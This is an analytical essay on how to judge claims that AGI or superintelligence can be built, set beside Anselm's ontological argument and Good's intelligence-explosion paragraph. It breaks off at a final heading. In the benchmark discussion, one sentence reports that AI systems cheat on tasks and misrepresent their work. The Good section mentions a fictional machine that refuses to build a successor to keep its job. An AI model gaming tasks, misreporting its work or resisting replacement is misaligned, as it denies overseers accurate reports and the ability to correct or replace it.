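# Judging whether an advanced AI system can be built before anyone has built it

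## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

A feasibility claim is a claim that people can build a specified kind of machine with specified resources, usually by a specified time. The best-known feasibility claims in artificial intelligence (AI) concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. AGI is an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, ever faster, until they far exceed human ability. Some researchers expect all three within years, while others think nobody will ever build even AGI.

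Nobody can inspect a machine that does not exist, so anyone who thinks it can be built must rely on other evidence, such as a law of physics, an example from nature, a measured trend or an expert's opinion. How much any of these supports the belief depends on exactly what the person is claiming. "Superintelligence is possible" can be a nearly empty remark or a startling forecast, depending on what the speaker means.

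### Three grades of possibility

The weakest thing the sentence can mean is that the system is conceptually possible, which requires only that its description contain no contradiction. A kettle that boils water without drawing energy from anywhere is conceptually possible. It is not physically possible, because the laws of nature don't allow it to exist. Hot water holds more energy than cold water, and the extra energy has to come from somewhere.

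A railway tunnel under the Atlantic from Ireland to Newfoundland would break no law of nature. But it is not technically feasible, at least for now, meaning that people could not build it with the knowledge and resources they have or can reasonably expect to get.

Anything that passes a later test also passes the earlier ones, but passing an earlier test is little evidence that it will pass the later ones. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) keeps these steps separate. It takes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s definition of a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities, and uses it to define a set of machines. This definition doesn't settle whether the set has any members. The paper argues separately that the set "almost surely" has members, provided that AGI is possible.

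### Four things to fix

Even "technically feasible" is too loose to judge until the speaker has fixed four things:

- the performance that counts: what the machine must do, how well, and compared with whom;
- the method, or an explicit statement that any method will do;
- the resources, such as money, computing power and energy;
- the date.

If a claim that an advanced AI system can be built gives no date, failure to build one by any particular year does not refute it. If it also leaves out the required performance, its defenders can choose the threshold after they have seen the results. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, list irrefutability among the costs of such underspecified goals. When the claim doesn't specify a method, a critic may show that one technique will not reach the goal and mistakenly conclude that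 no technique will.

Here is "superintelligence is possible" again, as four claims of rising strength.

1. *The idea of a superintelligence is coherent.* This needs only an analysis of the description that turns up no contradiction. No experiment bears on it.
2. *The laws of nature allow a machine that greatly outperforms the best human specialists in almost every intellectual field, by some method, with any amount of matter, energy and time.* This needs physics: what limits there are on computation, and whether human brains already sit close to them.
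3. *People could build such a machine at some date, by a method they know or can expect to find, with resources that a large economy could spare.* Now the evidence has to include a design, or at least a list of the unsolved problems with a reason to think each one soluble, and some estimate of the cost.
4. *By the end of 2035 a company could build such a machine by enlarging and refining today's language models, for less than a trillion dollars.* (Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it.) This needs measurements of how those models are improving in the fields that count, a reason to expect the improvement to continue as far as the threshold, and costs that fit the budget.

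Each claim implies the ones above it, so the fourth cannot be more probable than the third. People often argue loosely by defending the second claim and then talking as if they had also shown the fourth.

The order of difficulty is reversed for a sceptic. Denying the fourth claim only requires showing that one method will fail within one budget and deadline, while denying the second requires ruling out every method forever. Someone who calls superintelligence impossible therefore has much more to prove than someone who doubts that language models will produce it by 2035, although the two often sound as if they agree.

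### Belief, disbelief and suspended judgement

A person who weighs the evidence for a properly stated claim can reach one of three positions. Belief is justified if the evidence makes the claim likely enough to accept, and disbelief is justified if the evidence makes it likely enough to be false. Otherwise, the right response is to suspend judgement.

The third position is easy to overlook because a bad argument for a claim feels like evidence against it. Suppose that every published argument for the feasibility of AGI contained a mistake. Those arguments would then give the reader no reason to believe the claim, and she would be where she was before reading them. To disbelieve it, she would need something more, such as a law of nature that rules out AGI.

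*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) tries to justify disbelief in AGI. It restates an earlier monograph's thesis that AGI is impossible, not just distant or difficult, and attacks two opposing arguments. The first is that brains are physical systems and computers can compute whatever physical systems do, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. The second is based on rising test scores. If both attacks succeed, readers have two fewer reasons to believe in AGI, but that alone justifies only suspending judgement. Justifying disbelief depends on the monograph's positive case for impossibility. Likewise, an optimist who finds a flaw in a proof that AGI is impossible has not shown that anyone can build it.

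People can also suspend judgement and still act. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find a coherent pathway to an intelligence explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They do not claim that an explosion will happen, but they argue that governments should prepare for one because the stakes are high and there would be too little time to prepare once it had begun.

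### Definitions that move the target

Performance is the hardest of the four parts to specify. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The term AGI became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. As machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Meeting this last standard would not fulfill Minsky's prediction, which included physical work.

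Current definitions of AGI differ in what they measure and in how much they require. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Press reports from December 2024, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that instead required systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, and sets 100% at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels running from "emerging" to "superhuman". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that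 there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. A cheap program that did one lucrative thing could earn $100 billion while failing most of the psychological battery, and a system that passed the whole battery could cost too much to run at a profit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives the same explanation for disputes over whether AGI is possible at all, and adds that the disputants do not say which definition they are using. Some disputants also have a stake in the answer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,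 has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing coding ability comparable to that of her company's top engineers.

Superintelligence has a more stable core meaning, but "greatly exceeds" can cover very different margins. One definition in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' collection requires a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is much more than beating every specialist by a clear margin. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) avoids a threshold by placing AGI and superintelligence on one continuous scale, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. The agent at the top of the scale has the maximum score by definition, and is a theoretical limit that nobody offers as a design.

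The most important distinction in claims about intelligence explosions is between the process and its outcome. The process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses that term even when the gains quickly fizzle out, and reserves "explosion" for the most extreme growth. Evidence that AI systems already help to build their successors is therefore evidence of the process, but does not settle the outcome. Chan and colleagues define the outcome by speed, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst that made five years of progress in six months and then stopped would meet their definition, but it might fall well short of Good's original picture, in which AI leaves human intelligence far behind. They also specify the method in the version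 that concerns them most, where the acceleration comes from better software alone, without better chips.

### Whether AGI already exists

Anything that exists is possible in all three grades, so if AGI is already here, the argument over its feasibility is finished. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 claimed that AGI is already here. It was by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works across philosophy and data science.

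They informally define general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". As Erika Johnson reported for the University of California, they hold that it does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike architecture or superhuman ability, since no individual person would pass the first two tests. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier includes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They say leading language models already meet the first two tiers. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but argue that people credit one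 another with general intelligence from behaviour alone, and that machines deserve the same treatment.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote the main reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*. They make three objections, some stronger than others.

They first object that the commentary redefines AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they see no evidence that any system has met that standard. A "yes" under the newer definition doesn't answer people who doubted that anyone could build AGI in the original sense, though the history of the word can't show what a machine is able to do.

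They also argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, because developers train systems for the tests and performance can drop in settings that differ only slightly from them. This is the easiest part of the dispute to resolve, because experiments can settle it. Some of the critics' evidence is weak. They cite a forecast of small productivity gains and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns, but both figures depend on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. Their remark that models struggle with long tasks is also out of date. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The critics' case on reliability is stronger, since the same paper describes systems that cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and fail at some debugging that experienced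 people can do.

Their remaining objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Experimenters trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and the birds then sorted new photographs correctly, but few would conclude from this that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more relevant comparison, humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

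This could be a complaint about performance, since misplaced confidence is a defect that a better test would catch, or a claim that behaviour never suffices. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the second claim in the comments at Daily Nous, arguing that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any test Turing imagined, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does. Higher test scores will not change the mind of a reader who rejects functionalism. So anyone making a feasibility claim has to specify whether it concerns what the machine does or how the machine does it. Questions about jobs or security require only a claim about what it does.

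Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), is an example of an objection that claims no more than its premise would support. He argues that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, sufficiently explains their behaviour, so the behaviour gives no reason to infer understanding. He adds that this does not make AGI impossible in principle. One can dispute his premise, since knowing how a system learned is not the same as knowing what it learned.

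*Nature* asked in a headline whether AI has "human-level intelligence". The question is hard to answer partly because the phrase covers various related abilities that need not improve together. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) therefore answers yes in one sense and no in another.

### Naming the tasks and the budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns that complaint into a formal argument. In his notation, "A is AGI" must be written as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. One of his conditions, breadth, requires that the system have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching a set score on a task drawn at random from μ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

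Whether a system meets a standard can depend on the index. Suppose a system succeeds at every coding task and fails at every legal one, and the standard requires success 90% of the time. The same system passes if 95% of the tasks are coding and fails if half are legal. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without the index are undefined rather than false.

The popular one-sentence definitions do poorly by this standard. "Human-level" leaves open which humans, which tasks and which tools are meant. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no algorithm can solve, and if the speaker excludes those, the meaning of the claim depends entirely on which problems remain. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*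 (2026) uses the same theorem against definitions that claim true generality, and argues that definitions modelled on humans are not general either. The theorem is sound, but its average includes countless patternless tasks that nobody wants done, so it refutes the literal definition without ruling out the machine that most people have in mind.

Majumdar also overstates one result when he says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The verdict does depend on the mix, but his theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate δ. A system that fails 5% of the time, under a standard that tolerates 10%, still meets that standard after any shift of less than five percentage points.

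Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the example claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared it with five families of definition. A definition based on task performance could certify the claim, but definitions based on graded levels, psychological test batteries and the efficiency of learning new skills did not. The economic definition left the claim undecided without evidence that the systems replace workers. He alone chose and scored the definitions, and newer systems have surpassed the 2024 and 2025 test results he used. A fresh run might change several of the verdicts, but it would still have to begin by choosing a definition.

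Neither paper supplies everything that a feasibility claim needs. Majumdar's index describes a system that somebody could already test, in terms of its tasks, its scores and the resources it may use while running. A claim about a system that nobody has built must also specify a separate budget for building it, the methods the builders may use and their deadline.

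## Ontological arguments and the objections to them

An ontological argument is an attempt to infer that something exists, nearly always God, from its concept or definition alone. A definition normally leaves open whether anything fits it. Someone who has defined "black swan", for example, still has to look for one to find out whether any exist.

The first and best-known ontological argument comes from Anselm of Canterbury, a monk who later became an archbishop. It takes up one paragraph in chapter 2 of his *Proslogion*, a short book written as a prayer in about 1078. The selection *Anselm of Canterbury on God's Existence* gives a modern translation. Anselm tries to show that the Fool in the Psalms, who says in his heart that there is no God, contradicts himself.

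### Anselm's argument

Anselm begins by saying that believers take God to be something than which nothing greater can be thought. "Greater" here means better or more excellent, not larger. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The Fool understands the words "that than which nothing greater can be thought".
2. Whatever someone understands exists in that person's understanding.
3. So that than which nothing greater can be thought exists in the Fool's understanding.
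4. Suppose that it exists only there, and not in reality.
5. It can be thought to exist in reality as well.
6. Existing in reality is greater than existing in the understanding alone.
7. So something greater than it can be thought, namely the same thing existing in reality.
8. But nothing greater than it can be thought. The supposition in step 4 has led to a contradiction, so it is false, and that than which nothing greater can be thought exists in reality.

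In chapter 3 Anselm goes further and argues that a being that cannot be thought not to exist is greater than one that can, so God cannot be thought not to exist. Some scholars think chapter 3 contains the main proof and chapter 2 only a first attempt.

Most readers suspect that ontological arguments rely on a trick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Bertrand Russell observed that it is much easier to feel sure that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Critics have faulted different steps, and one of the earliest objections was made without identifying a faulty step.

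### The lost island

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier in France, answered on the Fool's behalf soon after the *Proslogion* appeared. *Gaunilo's Reply on Behalf of the Fool* describes an island in the ocean, richer in delights than any other land, which people call the Lost Island because nobody can find what does not exist. Anyone can understand this description. Someone might then argue that the island must be real, because otherwise any real country would be more excellent and the island would not be the most excellent after all. Gaunilo says he would think the man was joking, or else would not know which of them was the greater fool.

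This is a parody argument, which has the same form as another argument but an absurd conclusion. This one replaces Anselm's phrase with "that island than which no greater island can be thought". The Fool understands the words, so the island exists in his understanding. If it existed only there, he could think of a greater island, the same one existing in reality. But no greater island can be thought, so the island is real. Speaks (2005) compares the two arguments in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* and finds that their logic is identical.

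The same test works on any argument. Two arguments of the same form are either both valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises, or both invalid. If they are invalid, the original fails. If they are valid, the parody must have a false premise, because its conclusion is false, and a defender of the original must find a premise that is true there but false in the parody. The test is fair only if the parody's premises are no less acceptable than the original's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a parody counts only against the formulation it copies. Even a successful parody doesn't locate the mistake, so parodies are most useful when people are confident that an argument fails but cannot agree where.

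Anselm promised to find the Lost Island and give it to anyone who could apply his reasoning to anything else. He also complained that Gaunilo had misquoted him by writing about what is "greater than everything". The complaint is fair, because the greatest thing that exists need not be the greatest thinkable. Everest is higher than every other mountain on Earth, but anyone can think of a higher one. Gaunilo's island, similarly, is only better than all other lands. This is easy to fix, and the version with "no greater island can be thought" already does so. Hopkins (1975) suggests that Anselm would still have objected, because Anselm thought, perhaps wrongly, that a proper parallel needed an island than which nothing at all greater can be thought.

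Anselm's main reply was that God differs from islands. He argued that anything that can be thought not to exist, as an island can, can also be thought to have a beginning and an end, and so cannot be that than which nothing greater can be thought. *That Anselm's God Exists and Gaunilo's Island Does Not*, a later defence, concludes that nothing else can legitimately be substituted for God in the argument, because the result would be a thing that both can and cannot be thought not to exist.

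This is a good reason to deny that the island exists, but Gaunilo never believed it did. A reply to him needs to identify which premise becomes false when the subject is an island. If an apparently harmless description leads to a contradiction, a critic can as reasonably blame the steps of the argument as the description.

In 1974 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that an island could always have one more palm tree, however many it already has. Islands therefore have no maximum greatness, just as there is no largest whole number, and the phrase "that island than which no greater island can be thought" is incoherent. Knowledge does have a maximum, which is knowing everything. If Plantinga is right, step 1 is true of Anselm's phrase but false of Gaunilo's.

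Beyond a certain point, more palm trees make an island worse. Hopkins notes that Gaunilo shows no sign of thinking that bigger islands are better, just as people don't think that bigger flowers are. Brian Garrett therefore defined the perfect island by ideal quantities, such as the ideal size and the ideal number of coconuts. Danielyan, in *On behalf of St Anselm*, answers that no single size is ideal, since the ideal island for N people is smaller than the ideal island for N + 1. He may be right that "ideal" means little without a purpose. But his argument that one can always think of a greater island assumes that room for one more inhabitant always makes an island greater, which Garrett denies.

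The parody doesn't need an island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using a score on a test that has a maximum mark. Even if nobody has ever scored 100 out of 100, an argument of Anselm's form seems to prove that somebody has. Plantinga's reply doesn't help here because the score has a maximum, so a defender has to find some other difference between the parody and Anselm's argument.

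### The picture in the painter's mind

Gaunilo also thought the argument goes wrong at steps 2 and 3, where Anselm moves from understanding some words to having a thing in the understanding. Anselm's example was a painter, who has a picture in his understanding before he starts work but does not yet think that it exists. Once he has painted it, he has it in his understanding and understands that it exists.

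Gaunilo answers that a planned picture is a poor model for God. Before the painter paints it, the picture is part of his craft, and so of his intelligence. Gaunilo borrows Augustine's example of a carpenter about to make a chest. The chest in the carpenter's craft is alive because it belongs to his living soul, but the wooden chest is not alive. But when someone hears about a thing and grasps a truth about it, that truth is distinct from the understanding that grasps it. If there is something than which nothing greater can be thought, it is not part of the Fool's mind, as a plan he could carry out would be. One can add that a planned picture becomes real because the painter paints it, whereas nobody makes God.

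Gaunilo thinks the Fool has little more than a phrase in his understanding. If the Fool hears about a man he has never met, he can form an idea of him from his knowledge of other men, though the man may not exist because the speaker may have been lying. He has no such knowledge from which to form an idea of God. If understanding a phrase is enough to put something in his understanding, then any number of unreal things are there too.

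Anselm replied to both points in the exchange that the Medieval Sourcebook prints as *In Behalf of the Fool*. He says he used the painter only to show that a thing can be in someone's understanding without that person understanding that it exists, not to suggest that God resembles an unpainted picture. He also says the phrase has meaning, because people can work up to it from lesser goods: a good that never ends is better than one that ends, one that also never began is better still, and one that never changes is better than that. He accepts that the unreal things are in the understanding in the same way, since he had yet to prove that God was more than an idea.

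He is right about what the example was for. But on this modest reading of "in the understanding", step 3 means only that the Fool understands a description, which makes the later steps harder to justify. In steps 4 to 7, Anselm compares a thing that exists only in the understanding with the same thing existing in reality, as if one object could be in either place. People can understand the phrase "the really existing tallest inhabitant of Mars", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, without inferring that Mars has inhabitants.

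Gaunilo's simplest and most damaging remark is that he has not yet admitted that the being in question is greater than any real thing, because he has not admitted that it exists. He wants proof that it exists somewhere before anyone infers what else is true of it from its being greater than everything else. The definition alone requires the Fool to accept only that *if* anything is God, nothing greater than it can be thought.

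### Leibniz: is the concept possible?

Plantinga's reply to the island objection depends on the point that a phrase can sound intelligible and still describe something impossible. A critic can turn this point against Anselm. Leibniz had already made it in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684) against the version of the argument that Descartes had revived, in which God is by definition the most perfect being, existence is a perfection, and so God exists. Leibniz says this argument shows only that if God is possible, then God exists.

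Leibniz's example is the fastest possible motion. If a wheel turned at that speed and one of its spokes were lengthened past the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than a nail on the rim, so the wheel's motion would not be the fastest. (Leibniz wrote long before physicists found that nothing can travel faster than light.) Everybody understands "the fastest motion", but the description contains a hidden contradiction, and anything can be derived from a contradiction. Anselm's phrase might contain one too. This puts step 5 in doubt, since an impossible thing cannot exist in reality, whatever anyone seems to be thinking.

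Leibniz therefore distinguishes nominal definitions, which only list the features that set a thing apart from others, from real definitions, which also show that the thing is possible. He says we can know that something is possible from experience, since whatever exists is possible, or by analysing its concept into parts that we know are possible and compatible, as we do when we understand how the thing could be produced.

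Leibniz did not think the gap was fatal. He argued that perfections are simple and unanalysable, so nobody can demonstrate that any two of them conflict, and he concluded that one being can have them all. But perfections could still conflict even if nobody can demonstrate it. In a later passage, reprinted in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Philosophers' Criticisms of Anselm's Ontological Argument for the Being of God*, he claims a right to presume that any being is possible until somebody proves the contrary. That presumption is reasonable for an ordinary hypothesis, because granting that a thing is possible does not commit anyone to its existence. But by Leibniz's own account, anyone who grants that God is possible must also grant that God exists.

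### Kant: what existence adds

Immanuel Kant attacked step 6, the claim that existing in reality is greater than existing in the understanding alone. In his view, existence is not a "real predicate", a property that adds something to the concept of a thing. A hundred real thalers, the silver coins of his day, contain no more than a hundred possible ones. If they contained more, the concept of a hundred thalers would not be an accurate concept of the real coins. So someone who thinks of God as existing thinks that something matches the concept he already had, and has not thought of anything greater.

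Kant concedes that a hundred real thalers make a difference to his finances. A defender of Anselm can use this to argue that Anselm was comparing things, not concepts, and that a real God is greater than an imaginary one as real money is better than imaginary money. But this argument requires the Fool's understanding to contain something beyond the description that is less great than a real God, and Gaunilo had already challenged that. Philosophers still dispute whether existence is a property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that sceptics can reject ontological arguments without settling the question.

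Another of Kant's objections does not depend on that dispute. Kant says it is self-contradictory to suppose that there is a triangle without three angles, but not to reject the triangle together with its angles. In the same way, someone can say "there is no God" without contradicting himself, although "God exists but lacks existence" is a contradiction. If existence is written into the definition of God, *The Critique of Pure Reason* calls the result "a mere tautology", a statement that is true only because it repeats itself. To learn whether anything matches the concept, one has to go beyond the concept. Kant compares trying to learn this from the concept alone to a merchant trying to grow richer by adding zeros to his accounts.

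### The modal version

Several twentieth-century philosophers, including Charles Hartshorne, Norman Malcolm and Plantinga, shifted the argument from existence to necessary existence, an idea close to Anselm's chapter 3. Their versions use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in which a "possible world" is a complete way things could have been. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one possible world and necessary if it is true in all of them.

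1. It is possible that God exists.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
3. So God exists necessarily, and therefore exists.

G stands for "God exists", ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily". Premise 1 is ◇G, so G is true in some possible world. By premise 2, □G is also true in that world, which gives ◇□G. The arguments normally assume the modal system S5, in which what is necessary does not vary from one world to another, so ◇□G implies □G. G is therefore true in every possible world, including the actual one, so God exists.

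The proof is valid in S5, and many versions define God so that premise 2 is automatically true. The argument's success then depends almost entirely on premise 1, which looks like a small concession because most people who doubt that God exists would say that he might.

But that "might" usually expresses ignorance. Someone who has not done the calculation may say that 4,294,967,297 might be prime. Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it, so there is no possible world in which it is prime. Premise 1 is about what could have been the case, so a person who merely doesn't know whether God exists has not granted it.

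A sceptic can also run the argument backwards, starting with "It is possible that God does not exist" and keeping premise 2. If God existed in any possible world, he would exist in all of them, including the one in which he does not. So he exists in none, and God is impossible. This reverse argument is just as valid as the original. The two starting premises cannot both be true, and nothing in either argument favours one over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the symmetry problem. Some theists have offered independent reasons for preferring premise 1, but the argument then depends on those reasons instead of on the definition of God. Woleński (2012), in *Was Gaunilo Right in His Criticism of Anselm?*, objects that using the possibility premise to prove that the most perfect being exists begs the question.

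Plantinga accepted that his version might not prove its conclusion. He claimed that its central premise is rational to accept, and that the argument therefore shows the conclusion is too. But anyone who thinks belief in God is irrational will think the same of the premise. A defence of Anselm at Religion Online credits him with showing something narrower, that God's existence cannot be a contingent fact, one that happens to be true or false, so logic must settle the question either way. That would be a real result, but it would not establish whether God exists.

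### What the critics claimed

Gaunilo believed in God. He writes that he understands beyond all doubt that God exists and cannot fail to exist, and Anselm answered him as a fellow Catholic. He praised the rest of the *Proslogion* and asked only for a more solid demonstration of the claims at its beginning. According to Woleński, Gaunilo meant to show that the proof was invalid, not that its conclusion was false.

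Leibniz also believed in God and thought he could complete the ontological proof. Thomas Aquinas rejected the proof and argued for God's existence from observed features of the world instead. Kant, who was not an atheist either, held that theoretical reasoning could not settle the question. In the passage reprinted in the Medieval Sourcebook, he says that an existence outside all experience cannot be declared absolutely impossible, but that nothing can justify assuming it.

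These critics therefore claimed only that the argument gives nonbelievers no good reason to believe in God. They needed to find only one gap in the proof to show this. To show that God does not exist, they would have needed a separate argument, for instance that omnipotence and perfect goodness are incompatible, and none of them offered one.

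## Whether Good's argument defines its machine into existence

In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared Anselm's proof of God's existence with the best-known argument for an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Chiang thought people were trying to argue a machine into existence, much as Anselm had tried to do with God. Whether Chiang is right matters to anyone who expects superintelligence because of Good's argument.

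### Good's paragraph

The argument fills one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. In outline:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
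4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 and 2 imply that the machine would be far better than any human at designing machines. It is less obvious that it could design something better than itself, and Good's paragraph contains no argument for that. Good does discuss a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He says such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the worry that a machine might be unwilling to design a better one, but doesn't show that it would be able to.

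Steps 3 and 4 cover what an ultraintelligent machine could do and what would happen then, but not whether anyone can build one. Elsewhere in the paper, Good gives his reasons for believing that someone can.

### Why Good expected someone to build it

Good warns that his paper is speculative and contains no blueprint. Much of the paper sets out a theory of how brains assemble concepts. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a cell assembly, a large set of neurons that fire together for about half a second and quieten the rest of the cortex. A word or a familiar phrase often has its own assembly. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller groups of its neurons stay active, typically for about ten seconds. He called these groups subassemblies and thought they help determine which assembly fires next.

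His example is people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The last six digits spoken determine the next one, as long as no run of six occurs twice in the memorised stretch. For example, 5 comes after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. One digit isn't enough, because different digits follow a 6 in different places. If subassemblies fade at different speeds, the ones still active at any moment record the last six digits and their order.

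If Good was right, a large network of simple parts can remember and think, and engineers might imitate one with artificial neurons. They would not have to program the meanings of words, because the network could learn them through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. But it would have to form abstractions, such as "vehicle" from buses and ferries. Good said that making sure it did this was one of the most vital problems in the design, and he didn't claim to have solved it. He also said that further theory and experiment might disprove his account of the brain.

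Even a correct theory of human memory would only help engineers match a human. Good relied on a guess about cost to get from there to an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support this.

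Good also considered funding, and thought that a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might be enough to simulate a whole brain. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes", although he admitted that the value might turn out to be negative. But he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, and even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". A thousandth of a Keynes was £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the most he expected anyone to provide was less than a three-hundredth of the price of a simulated brain. The high valuation gives people a reason to want the machine but doesn't make it easier to build.

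Good nevertheless concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make. He presented this as his opinion. As of October 2026, nobody has built one.

A single miss at slightly better than even odds is no disgrace, and it refutes only the claim with the date attached. It does suggest that Good's reasons were too weak to support a date. He was also too optimistic about hardware: he said that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and processors reached that speed around 2000. His picture of the machine has aged better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, working in parallel, with great facility in ordinary language, which is a fair rough description of today's leading systems. (He also thought that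 its neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.)

### Chiang's comparison

Chiang's *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay in *The New Yorker*, begins with a short version of Anselm's proof and then quotes Good's paragraph. Chiang says that both arguments depend heavily on their initial definitions, which people accept without examining because they look reasonable. He thinks an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more one examines Good's assumptions, and he supports this with separate arguments about IQ, compilers and the number of people that innovation requires.

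He is asking "what constitutes good justification for belief", and like Anselm's critics, he claims only that the argument gives no good reason for belief. Defining an ultraintelligent machine, he says, is "not sufficient reason" to conclude that anyone can build one. He does not claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and he doubts that anyone could.

That is a demand for evidence, and a reader who accepts it should suspend judgement until there is some. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* turned it into a prediction. It reported Chiang's view that the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, resembles an ontological argument, and added, "In other words, it probably won't happen." But a flaw in the argument for the singularity doesn't show that it's unlikely, just as a flaw in Anselm's proof of God doesn't show that God doesn't exist.

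Chiang is partly responsible for the misreading. In his last paragraph he says that human intelligence will never be left far behind, which is a much stronger claim than that Good's definition gives no reason to expect that it will be. The comparison with Anselm cannot support the word "never", which has to rest on his other arguments and on his judgement in 2021 that people were a long way from creating even one human-equivalent AI. A reader in late 2026 has to check that judgement against newer systems.

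The AI researcher François Chollet had openly made a stronger claim than Chiang's in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Its title commits him to ruling out an explosion, which Chiang's point about justification does not do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

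### What the definition does and doesn't do

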